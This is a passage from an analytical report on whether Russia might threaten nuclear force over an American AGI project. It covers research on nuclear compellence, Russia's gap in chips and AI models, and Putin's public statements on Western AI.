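Kroenig's cases come from a general database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither had demanded anything of the other. A state can also "win" a crisis by deterring an attack or by fighting. Such cases may show that nuclear superiority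 is useful without showing that it makes opponents give in to demands.

Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that Kroenig's result disappears under other reasonable ways of coding and modelling the cases. In their analysis, success was associated with an assured ability to retaliate, not with a larger arsenal. Charles Glaser, a nuclear strategist, objects in an H-Diplo roundtable that superiority matters little once each side can destroy the other. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, suggest that findings conflict because different nuclear crises work in different ways, so a study's result depends on which crises it includes.

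If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, Russia's arsenal would add little to a demand on the United States, and Moscow would have to rely on its other means of pressure. Under Kroenig's theory, Russia also has no clear advantage and may be slightly worse off. Its arsenal is larger only because it has more shorter-range weapons, most of which couldn't reach the United States. The United States has more strategic warheads, about 3,500 to 2,600 including those in storage, and the two countries' deployed strategic forces are nearly equal. The finding of Higgins and colleagues favors neither side, because both can retaliate.

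### Ten threats that were actually nuclear

Both studies share a weakness. Even the nuclear-armed states in them seldom made a nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, looked for cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and backed the demand with an explicit or implied nuclear threat. They found only ten. (The final version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, appeared in the journal Security Studies in June 2026.)

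| Year | Who threatened whom | Demand | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China (first threat) | Resume border talks | No |
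| 1969 | Soviet Union, China (second threat) | Resume border talks | Yes |
| 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for foreign troops | No |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorism | No |

Three successes out of ten is not negligible, but ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Sechser and Fuhrmann count the British and French withdrawal from Suez as a Soviet success. Downes and Glaser don't, because they think the two countries very likely left for other reasons.

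Moscow made half of these threats. The two over Berlin are probably the closest precedents for a demand over AGI, because Moscow told the United States and its allies to give up something they considered vital. It tested over twenty nuclear weapons in late 1958 and about fifty in late 1961, but Western forces stayed in Berlin. Moscow's one success was against China, which was much weaker. Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities, and Beijing returned to border talks. China kept its nuclear programme, which Moscow hadn't demanded it give up. No nuclear power abandoned a major technology at home in any of the ten cases.

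### If a threat only has to raise the risk

People who take the Russian threat more seriously have a good reply to much of this. Moscow only needs to convince Washington that the danger of an accident will keep growing until somebody backs down, not that Russia would deliberately start a war it couldn't survive. The stakes might also be higher than in any past crisis, because Russia could fear losing its independence for good. Kennedy never believed that Soviet missiles in Cuba would do that to the United States.

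Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that leaders will gamble like this, because leaders prefer to stay in control. In their data, nuclear challengers made some show of force in 78% of cases and non-nuclear challengers in 74%, a difference too small to suggest that nuclear weapons make states bolder. But these figures cover military displays of every kind, and they are weak evidence of how a government would act if it thought it was about to lose everything.

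The argument about stakes weakens their case more. They explain past failures mainly by saying that challengers rarely had enough at stake. They accept that nuclear weapons could give leverage if the stakes were exceedingly high or the challenger's conventional forces were too weak, but consider such conditions exceedingly rare. A Russia that feared permanent subordination and couldn't stop an American AI project by conventional means would meet both conditions. Downes and Glaser likewise expect nuclear threats to be more likely in these conditions, and think such threats can work if they reveal how much the challenger cares. The poor historical record is therefore weaker evidence about AGI than it looks.

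To threaten nuclear war over AGI, Moscow would have to reveal a fear that Washington might not share. American officials who thought AGI posed no danger to Russia's survival would probably see Russian alarm as a bargaining tactic. If they thought AGI would decide the balance of power, they would find Moscow's fear more believable but have a stronger reason to keep developing it. Downes and Glaser add that governments that stay in a crisis as it escalates tend to be about equally committed, so neither can count on the other to give way. They expect catching an opponent unprepared with a sudden threat to help mainly when the challenger could do far more nuclear damage than its target, and Russia has no such advantage over the United States.

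Moscow would also need the United States to stay stopped. Kennedy needed the missiles gone once, whereas an AI company could restart a training run the following month. Suppose that Russia kept up the pressure at a 2% risk of nuclear war a year, and again considered war ten times as bad as domination. The total risk after *n* years would be

$$1-0.98^{n},$$

which is about 10% after five years and 11% after six. By the sixth year Moscow would have run a greater risk than even a threat certain to prevent domination could justify. The risk would be smaller if Washington gave in quickly and Russia could relax, which is more likely if Moscow asks for something Washington can grant in a few weeks, such as a treaty that bars AI-enabled attacks on nuclear forces.

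## How far Russia is behind in chips and AI models

Russia's best AI models are about a year behind the American leaders and six months behind the Chinese ones, according to Sberbank, the state-owned bank that builds them. Its chip factories are about twenty years behind. Russia can therefore have fairly good AI, but only by using hardware that other countries make. The argument that Russia would make a nuclear threat depends on it being unable to win the race to AGI or to catch up later. It almost certainly can't win, but whether it can keep following at a distance depends largely on China.

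### What Russian factories can make

Russia doesn't produce advanced chips, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Its largest chipmaker, Mikron, mass-produces chips at about 90 nanometres, a rough label for how finely a factory can draw a circuit (smaller is better). Intel reached that level in 2004. Such chips are good enough for bank cards, metro tickets and a lot of military equipment, but not for AI. Nvidia's A100, the leading American AI chip of 2020, is a 7-nanometre design with 54 billion transistors. Russian engineers have designed processors too advanced for Russian factories to make, which TSMC manufactured in Taiwan until it stopped in 2022.

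The hardest step in making chips is lithography, in which a machine uses light to project the circuit onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines for the most advanced chips, and it can't sell them to Russia. By early 2025 a centre in Zelenograd had built a Russian lithography machine with a Belarusian partner. It works at 350 nanometres, the state of the art in the mid-1990s, and its makers planned a 130-nanometre version for 2026.

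A research institute in Nizhny Novgorod has a far more ambitious roadmap, with machines for making 40-nanometre chips by 2028, 28-nanometre chips by 2032 and chips below 10 nanometres by 2036. This schedule looks very optimistic, because ASML needed about twenty years and a large network of foreign suppliers to turn its most advanced method into a product. Even if Russia kept to the schedule, its factories could make something like an A100 only about fifteen years after Nvidia did, so home-made chips won't help Russia if AGI arrives within the next ten years.

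### Computing power

Russian companies therefore need foreign chips for their compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. AsiaOne reports that their supercomputers date from before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and that American sanctions have since halted imports of the chips they need. At the end of 2021 Russia's four strongest supercomputers all used the A100:

| Supercomputer | Owner | A100 chips |
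|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 |
| Christofari Neo | Sberbank | 792 |

Together, the four Russian machines have 4,568 chips. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis with about 100,000 of Nvidia's next chip, the H100, which is roughly three times as fast. The Memphis site therefore started with about 70 times the computing power of all four Russian machines. It needed around 150 megawatts of electricity, while the Russian servers would draw about 4. In the same year China Mobile, a state telecoms company, opened a cluster of about 18,000 Chinese-made AI chips in Harbin. The United States and China have both built larger sites since.

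Russia has more than these four machines now, though it's hard to tell how much more, because its companies keep details of their data centres confidential. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped about 1,100 Dell servers to Russia in five months, for some $300 million. Each server of that type holds eight top-end AI chips. If all the servers arrived full of H100s or similar chips, Russia gained nearly 9,000 chips, more than it had in all four supercomputers. The total would still be only about a tenth of what the Memphis site had in 2024. There may well have been other shipments.

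Sberbank also seems to have found newer chips. The model card for its July 2026 flagship, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, mentions training in "native FP8", a compact number format that speeds up the calculations. The A100 has no circuits for FP8, which Nvidia introduced with the H100, a chip that went on sale after the invasion. Sberbank probably imported such chips through third countries or used somebody else's abroad, though it may have found another supplier. Sanctions have made advanced chips scarce and expensive in Russia but haven't kept them out.

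### GigaChat 4 and the Yandex models

Sberbank presented its newest model, GigaChat 4, at its AI Journey conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026 and published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. The model has 708 billion weights but uses only about 41 billion for each word or piece of a word it processes (Antipov, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, 2026). It can plan a task, run code, check the result and correct its mistakes for several hours without help. Sberbank acknowledged in its press release that the world's leading models could already work this way (quoted in ПРАЙМ, *Сбербанк представил новую языковую модель GigaChat 4*, 2026).

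The published figures allow a rough estimate of the computing power that went into it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Sberbank aimed for about 20 trillion tokens, so the main training run took about

$$6 \times (41 \times 10^{9}) \times (20 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.9 \times 10^{24}$$

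operations. The four supercomputers of 2021 could do that in about 100 days, if they did nothing else and ran at 40% of their peak speed. The Memphis site could have done it in under two days at the same efficiency. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, are about four times as high.

GigaChat 4 is nevertheless much better than GPT-4 was, because methods have improved. In Sberbank's tests, it solved 81% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, compared with 65% for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model completes tasks through a command line, it scored 71%, ahead of China's DeepSeek 4.1 (62%), about level with another Chinese model, GLM-5.3 (72%), and behind the French Mistral 4 Large (78%). But it scored only 24% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 43% for DeepSeek 4.1.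 Sberbank may have put most of its effort into programming.

Scores like these depend a good deal on how the developer runs the test. Sberbank now reports 65% on SWE-bench Verified and 30% on Terminal-Bench for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, but its earlier model card gave 43% and 13%. The newer figures might reflect a later version of the model or better software around it. In *Import AI 417*, Clark (2025) found that the GigaChat models available for download in June 2025 were significantly worse than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. He was suspicious of the closed versions, whose score on a coding test jumped from 38% to 87%. Outsiders can check GigaChat 4 more easily because its weights are public.

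For the question of a nuclear threat, the most useful measure of Russia's lag is how long after a foreign model a Russian one reaches the same level. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, estimated in October that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps 12 behind the top American ones, according to Vesti's *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (2026). Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, had also put the Chinese lead at six months, according to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026).

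They have an obvious interest in reporting a short lag, but other comparisons give similar or somewhat longer ones. GigaChat reached 80% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more than a year after American models did (Dubow, 2025). In September 2026 the technology site iXBT presented Sberbank's new reasoning model as the Russian answer to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both from early 2025 (Dexter, 2026, *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini*). The nearest American equivalents to GigaChat 4 are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 81% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, that August.

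| Date | Basis of comparison | Behind China | Behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | MMLU score (Dubow) | – | Over 12 months |
| July 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and DeepSeek V3.2, average of Sberbank's tests | 7 months | – |
| September 2026 | "Answer" to DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini (Dexter) | 20 months | 17 months |
| October 2026 | Frolov's estimate | 6 months | 12 months |
| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 on SWE-bench Verified | – | 12 months |
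| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 on Humanity's Last Exam | – | 15 months |

The September row is based on a headline, so it deserves the least weight. The other rows suggest that Russia has stayed roughly a year behind the United States for nearly two years. It is keeping pace with a fast-moving field, which is better than its computing power would suggest, but it isn't closing the gap.

Yandex, the country's main search company, is working on a smaller scale. In September 2026 it published Alice AI Foundation LLM, an experimental model that it trained from scratch as a step towards a future reasoning model (Открытые системы, *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель*, 2026). The model has 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time (Монахова, *Яндекс открыл доступ к новой ИИ-модели Alice AI Foundation LLM*).

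Russian developers sometimes take the weights of a Chinese model and train it further, as Yandex did with Qwen for YandexGPT 5 Pro in 2025. Sberbank borrows Chinese designs instead. On its page for *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (702B-A36B)*, it describes the model as inspired by DeepSeek V3 but trained from scratch on Sberbank's own data, and GigaChat 4 uses a DeepSeek method for handling long texts. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, Sberbank could probably keep building its own, but it would have to invent more methods itself and would fall further behind.

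### Why Russia is behind

Sberbank and Yandex both blame the shortage of chips, and Frolov calls limited access to them the main cause. Gref says that the winners in AI are those who can run many experiments in parallel, and he fears that the lag will persist. Speakers at a security conference in September, among them Yandex's director of AI development, expected the gap to widen for the same reason, according to BFM's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026). Frolov sees one advantage in coming second, because Russian developers can learn from what others have tried and spend far less. This helps explain why Russia is only a year behind, but it also means that Russia needs others ahead of it to copy.

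Companies that are behind would rather blame sanctions than themselves. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle, at least for models of the present size. Experts put the cost of developing GigaChat 4 at 4–6 billion roubles, or roughly $50–70 million, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). Sberbank made a profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024, so it could pay for many such models. But it couldn't match what American companies spend. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, some four times Sberbank's profit.

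Electricity isn't holding Russia back at the moment either, although Putin named it as a bottleneck at the November conference. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 15 megawatts, and one large nuclear reactor supplies about 1,000, enough for more than 600,000 H100s. That is far more chips than Russia is likely to get soon. Russia also plans to build 38 reactor units in less than two decades, partly to power AI, as NEI Magazine reported from the 2025 conference.

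The loss of people probably matters more. Gateway House (2026), an Indian think tank, lists sanctions and the brain drain since the invasion as obstacles that Moscow is trying to overcome with state-backed funding for AI companies. The best-known example of this loss is Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex and then set up Nebius in the Netherlands. In 2025 Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power, so some of the people who could have built large AI data centres in Russia are building them for an American company instead.

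The economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that the war, sanctions and emigration have widened a gap that Russia's institutions would have produced anyway. He recalls a 2016 conference at which Loren Graham, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Russian officials and executives, "You want the milk without the cow." Graham meant that Russia was good at inventing things but bad at turning them into businesses, because it had weak property rights, no political competition and no independent courts.

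Kiselev thinks little has changed since. New technology tends to enrich new people at the expense of the old elite, and where the courts are weak, the elite can take the new companies. He says this happened in Iran, where sanctions helped local versions of Amazon and Uber grow in the 2010s until insiders seized them. In Russia, he points out, research spending has barely changed as a share of the economy since 2010, and shares in the social network VK have lost more than 80% of their value in five years despite state support and little competition. He doubts that Microsoft would have signed its contract with a company in Russia even without sanctions, because Russian agencies could demand access to the data.

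This is a good explanation of why Russia has no OpenAI. But Kiselev also claims that regimes where a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation, which is hard to reconcile with China's progress. The Soviet Union also built nuclear weapons and spacecraft without property rights or independent courts. Sberbank itself has compared building a foundation model to a nuclear or space programme, according to Vedomosti's *Сбербанк назвал открытые ИИ-модели инструментом влияния на мировой рынок* (2026).

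The comparison has limits, because an AI developer has to keep buying new generations of chips, and American companies pay for theirs with private investment and revenue from customers worldwide. According to Kiselev, GigaChat is a niche product that sells mainly in Russia, especially to the state. If the sanctions ended now, Russia could probably buy enough chips to narrow the gap with China, but its institutions would still make it very hard to overtake anyone.

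### Borrowing what it can't build

The Russian government says it wants "sovereign AI", meaning AI that is built and controlled in Russia and that no one abroad can cut off. In practice, Russian companies are looking for help wherever they can find it.

China is the obvious source of chips. Huawei and other Chinese companies make AI chips that are worse than Nvidia's but far better than anything Russia can produce. Gref went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the most advanced ones, and a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Beijing might hesitate because Chinese developers are short of chips themselves and a company that supplied Sberbank would risk American sanctions. Sberbank has kept trying to raise its profile in China, and in July its first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, was promoting a complete Russian "AI stack" at a conference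 in Shanghai, according to a-ai.ru's *More Than Just a Prototype* (2026).

Russia might be able to use American chips through Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin at Sberbank's November conference that Russian companies could rely on his country's help. A month earlier Freedom Holding, a Kazakh bank, had announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, as part of a planned $2 billion AI centre. At eight chips per server, the order would provide up to 2,400 chips, with almost four times the computing power of Russia's four supercomputers of 2021. AsiaOne notes that many Russian companies operate freely in Central Asia, and Yandex is a very large employer in Kazakhstan.

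Russia may still not get to use the new chips. Freedom's head, Timur Turlov, was born in Russia but gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties there. If he rented the servers to Sberbank, he would risk losing his supply from Nvidia. A smaller Russian customer renting through a Kazakh company would be harder to notice, but it could hardly use enough of the cluster to train a frontier model without drawing attention.

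Moscow has at least eased its own restrictions on using data centres abroad. On 2 November, after Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres, Putin signed a decree that lets a government commission authorise the use of foreign ones if the Federal Security Service (FSB) agrees. The permission is temporary and is meant to keep existing services running, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya'da yurt dışındaki veri merkezlerinin kullanımına izin verildi*. Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) adds that private owners at home must reserve a tenth of their available space and capacity for the state. The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Private Data Centers to Set Aside 10% of Capacity* (2026) reports that Putin also ordered an inventory of private capacity, which suggests that the government doesn't know exactly how much there is.

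Models are much easier to borrow than chips. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and once a Russian company has downloaded them, nobody can take them back. Ordinary Russians use Chinese AI as well. In the first quarter of 2026 DeepSeek had a 29% share of AI users in Russia, behind Yandex's Alice AI with 67% but well ahead of ChatGPT with 7%, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026). (People can use more than one service, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

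A downloaded model still needs chips to run on. Sberbank suggests running GigaChat 4 on two servers with eight H100s each. If an AGI needed the same hardware and Russia had 10,000 such chips, it could run about 600 installations. A rival with a million chips could run more than 60,000 installations of the same model, about a hundred times as many, and use most of them to develop better AI.

### Shut out, or a dependent user?

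Russia currently looks much more like a dependent user of foreign AI than a country shut out of it. It can't make the chips advanced AI needs and is unlikely ever to lead, but it gets some hardware, copies published methods and has usable models within about a year of the leaders. It has to worry that it could lose its foreign supply if it makes threats, whereas a Russia completely shut out of advanced AI would have little to lose by trying to stop everyone else. While it has this access, Moscow does not have to choose between nuclear threats and having no advanced AI at all.

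But Russia depends mostly on China, which gives it a strong reason not to threaten a Chinese AGI project and only a weak reason not to threaten an American one. Threatening a Chinese project would endanger Russia's best source of models and its best hope of getting chips. Threatening an American project would put much less at risk, since the United States already refuses to sell Russia AI chips. Russia might lose access to Nvidia servers in Kazakhstan and find smuggling harder, and China might object to the risk of war, but these drawbacks would matter little to a government that thinks its independence is at stake.

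The arrangement might also break down as AGI came closer. A twelve-month lag matters little if AI improves steadily, but it could be decisive if the leader's AI had begun to improve itself. Chinese companies publish their weights partly to win users abroad, and Beijing could order them to stop once it considered the models too valuable to give away. Russia would keep the copies it had already downloaded, but they would soon be out of date, leaving it with little access to advanced AI when it had most reason to fear a rival's AGI. Russia's access to new Chinese models is therefore a better guide to its incentives than its progress in making chips. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models and Beijing still refused to sell Chinese chips to Sberbank, Moscow would have much less to lose from a confrontation.

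## What Russian leaders and officials say about Western AI

Whether Moscow would risk a confrontation over AGI also depends on what its leaders think AI can do and what they fear from it. Vladimir Putin talks about AI often, usually at Sberbank's annual AI Journey conference. He says AI will help decide which countries are powerful. He objects to Western dominance of AI, mostly because foreign models might change how Russians think or be switched off from abroad. He always proposes that Russia build its own. In the transcripts and press reports of his main AI speeches, he doesn't demand that another country stop developing AI or link a rival's AI to nuclear weapons.

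### From "ruler of the world" to strong AI

Putin's most famous remark about AI is that whoever leads in it "will be the ruler of the world". He said this to schoolchildren on 1 September 2017, during a televised lesson in the Yaroslavl Region for the start of the Russian school year (Kremlin, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future*, 2017).

Writers on the AI race often quote that sentence without the rest. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Putin added it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to have a monopoly. According to GantNews, he promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its AI with the world as it already shared atomic technology. Russia shares atomic technology by selling power stations, often with long contracts for fuel and maintenance, so the offer was partly a sales pitch. But it also suggests that he saw access to the leader's technology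 as a reasonable answer to a monopoly.

The government adopted its first national AI strategy two years later, with goals for 2030. In it, officials described "strong" AI, the usual Russian term for something like AGI, as a hard scientific problem, and treated it as a matter for researchers rather than the military. They wrote that solving it might do harm as well as good.

Putin called the dominance of foreign AI systems "unacceptable and dangerous" at the AI Journey conference in November 2023, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). He described a cultural danger, saying that a model that used only English-language data might treat Russian science, music and literature as if they didn't exist. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight ‘Dangerous’ Western Monopoly* also quotes him as warning that AI built to Western standards could be xenophobic.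 He promised a more ambitious AI strategy and wanted to increase Russia's supercomputing power by orders of magnitude.

In the same speech he said that banning AI would be pointless because it would develop elsewhere and Russia would fall behind. He was talking about bans within Russia, but his reasoning assumes that other countries will keep developing AI whatever Moscow does. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a plan to make them stop.

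He made the point again in November 2024 at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual meeting of foreign-policy experts, and said that Russia must have sovereign AI. The Education Ministry rushed these remarks into a patriotic lesson for older pupils. It was the first time the government had changed the course mid-semester because of a presidential speech, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new ‘patriotic’ lesson for high schoolers*. Teachers could also show a video of Mikhail Kovalchuk, a close associate of Putin who heads the country's main nuclear research institute. In the video he talked about how much energy AI needs and did not connect AI with nuclear weapons, though he would be a likely person to do so.

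Putin came closest to discussing AGI a month later. In the Kremlin's official English transcript, *AI Journey international conference* (2024), he says that a growing number of experts expect "strong artificial intelligence" in the foreseeable future. He defined it as technologies that will surpass humans in key activities, and said Russians had a duty to take part as equals in the global race to create it.

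This is the best public evidence that Putin takes AGI seriously, but it isn't very strong. He attributed the forecast to other people, moved on to genetics and new materials, and didn't say what would happen to Russia if somebody else won the race. He wanted Russia to do its own research for the sake of its scientific, technological and "worldview" sovereignty, because the people who build AI put their own values and history into it.

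### Dependence and the off switch

By November 2025 Putin was talking less about how Western models portrayed Russia and more about the risks of relying on them. "We cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems," he said at that year's AI Journey conference, as quoted in TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin*. His main reason was still that AI models produce so much new material that they can shape the worldview of entire countries.

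According to Bryanski (2025), in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, Putin also said that only Russian models should do national security and intelligence work, so that data wouldn't leave the country. He wanted AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles (about $137 billion) to the economy by 2030. According to TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*, he said that countries that already have AI agents and robots gain a lot in efficiency and productivity. He mentioned nuclear technology only as a source of electricity, from small reactors he wanted near the new data centres.

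A few days later Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior banker at Sberbank, compared AI with a nuclear project in an interview with Reuters. He said that countries with their own large language models were forming an "AI club" whose members would have outsized influence. He counted Russia among seven such countries and put it six to nine months behind the United States and China, according to a summary of the interview, *AI Is Like a Nuclear Project* (botbeat, 2025). He considered relying on foreign models for public services, health care or education an unacceptable risk, and thought latecomers would find it very hard to catch up.

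Vedyakhin's comparison was about status and cost. He didn't say that AI could destroy a country or that anyone should use nuclear weapons to stop it. He also put Russia inside the club, while the case for a nuclear threat requires Russia to be desperate. But like his colleagues, he has an interest in making Russia's lag look short, and he doesn't speak for the government on nuclear matters.

Putin used his strongest language at a government meeting on 10 April 2026, warning that Russia's sovereignty and "very existence" depended on its ability to keep pace with global change, according to RT's *Putin orders major AI project* (2026). This wording is the state broadcaster's paraphrase. He also said that AI agents were approaching a new level of independence, and that Russia must have its own AI for defence and security.

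The remark about existence is the closest Putin comes in these speeches to saying that AI threatens Russia's survival. But the danger he named was that Russia would fail to adapt. He didn't name an American project or say that one might disarm Russia, and his solution was a national plan to introduce AI throughout the economy by 2030. He told the same meeting that Russia needed its own language models to guarantee its security, then recommended using algorithms that foreign developers share freely (TASS's *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress — Putin*). TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models* reports that he wanted the Russian models to be globally competitive as well as sovereign. If he had expected a rival's AI to end Russia's independence soon, he would probably have talked about something faster than a deployment plan.

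### The speech of November 2026

In his most recent major speech on AI, on 26 November 2026, Putin said that AI must not be used against Russia's interests, according to Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026). That sentence could be read as a warning to Washington. He said Russia must never be in a position where people abroad "press a button and everything stops working" or secretly use a program for their own purposes.

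He explained that foreign partners had "simply left" at a certain point and put Russian companies in a difficult position. He was presumably referring to the Western firms that pulled out after the invasion of Ukraine. His complaint was about suppliers, and he proposed replacing them. He didn't threaten to retaliate against a country that used AI against Russia.

Putin asked for an updated national AI strategy that would run to 2036, a date that also appears in the headline of Vedomosti's *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* (2026). Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, lists four measures to support sovereign models:

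- digitise large amounts of reliable data and train Russian models on it
- make every mobile operating system offer users a choice of AI models, with Russian ones among them
- create conditions that attract investment in sovereign models and speed up their adoption
- use AI more widely in research and in national technology projects.

He also wanted private investors to help the state build data centres quickly, and he wanted new rules limiting what AI agents may do without human control. The strategy he described is mainly industrial policy. It would take years to produce results, so it makes sense only if Moscow expects to have that long.

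Putin had not changed his mind about banning AI. He said the state should protect itself, its critical infrastructure and its citizens, but shouldn't try to block the technology, because that was "simply impossible" (Prime, *Путин на AI Journey*, 2026). As in 2023, he was discussing Russian regulation.

Russian news outlets disagreed about whether Putin still thinks the leader in AI will rule the world. Infox (2026) reported that he repeated the warning and reminded the audience that he first gave it ten years ago. RBC (2026) reported that he revised it, because even the newest models don't guarantee superiority unless people and autonomous systems work together. He may well have recalled the old line and then qualified it. Luan's account supports RBC's emphasis, because in it Putin says that leadership requires Russia to reorganise management and production around such cooperation.

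The revision matters for the question of nuclear threats because if a country's power depends on how well it uses AI, Russia could do reasonably well with models a year behind the best, and an American breakthrough would be less frightening. Putin may not entirely believe this, since it is a convenient view for the leader of a country that can't build the best models. But he no longer tells Russians without qualification that the winner in AI takes everything.

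### How much space each complaint gets

Putin's objections to Western AI fall into four groups: its effect on Russian culture and information, the risk of dependence, the economic cost of falling behind, and the military threat. This is roughly how much attention he gave to each subject:

| Speech | Culture and information | Dependence and cut-off | Economy | Defence and military threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
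| November 2023 | Most | Some | A little | None reported |
| December 2024 | Some | A little | Most | One phrase |
| November 2025 | A lot | A lot | A lot | A little |
| April 2026 | None reported | A lot | Some | A lot |
| November 2026 | Some | A lot | A lot | A little |

These judgements are rough because most rely on what journalists chose to quote. The December 2024 transcript allows a better measurement. Putin's opening address has about 35 paragraphs. He devoted three to worldview sovereignty and the Russian thinkers AI should draw on, and four to how a Sberbank model was sorting the public's questions for his annual phone-in. He mentioned defence in one phrase, in a list of things that AI should improve.

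Defence does seem to be getting more attention. It was prominent in April 2026, and in November Putin said that AI could become a still more powerful instrument (*orudie*, which can also mean a gun) in human hands, including in the military sphere, according to RT's *Путин: ИИ может стать ещё более мощным орудием в руках человека* (2026). But when he talks about military AI, he mostly talks about what Russia should have rather than complaining about what America has. Even the "a lot" in the table is mainly about Russian capabilities.

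The audience explains some of this pattern. AI Journey is a trade conference hosted by a bank, so a president who speaks there will naturally talk about business and praise the bank's products. A count of Putin's speeches to military officers might look quite different, so this one doesn't measure how much he cares about defence relative to phone-ins. The cultural complaint is also useful at home because it justifies controls on what Russians can read.

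### Russian AI diplomacy

Abroad, Russian officials mostly offer to share AI and ask others not to monopolise it. In December 2024 Putin announced an alliance of AI associations from the BRICS countries and promised technical help to poorer states, including models in their own languages. In March 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin offered Russian AI to partners in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of former Soviet states (Business Magazine, *Russia Ready to Share AI Experience and Technologies, Says Prime Minister Mishustin*, 2026). In May Putin announced another international alliance, of business leaders and scientists (RT, *Putin announces international AI alliance*, 2026).

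Russia has few advanced chips to share, so these offers probably matter more as a bid for influence than as technology policy. But they commit Moscow to the principle that countries should not hold back each other's AI. In a joint statement in May 2024, Putin and Xi Jinping condemned the use of technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions for this purpose, referring to American export controls. If Russia later demanded that the United States halt an AI project, it would be trying to hold back another country's AI by much harsher means. A demand for a share of the technology would fit Russia's position much better.

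A country that feared its rivals' military AI might seek limits on it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. At Reykjavik in 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine the programme to the laboratory, but Reagan refused. Gorbachev's use of concessions is probably the closest precedent for how a weaker Moscow would try to stop an American technology that might make its missiles useless.

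At the United Nations, Russia has tended to resist limits on military AI rather than propose them. Its diplomats have argued for years that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons and that a new treaty would be premature. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution mostly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views.

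This is some evidence that Russian leaders aren't seriously alarmed, but it has other explanations. Russia uses AI in its drones in Ukraine and doesn't want rules that might constrain it. It also distrusts initiatives led by Western countries and may think that Washington would ignore any agreement. A government could fear American AI and still consider the UN useless for dealing with it.

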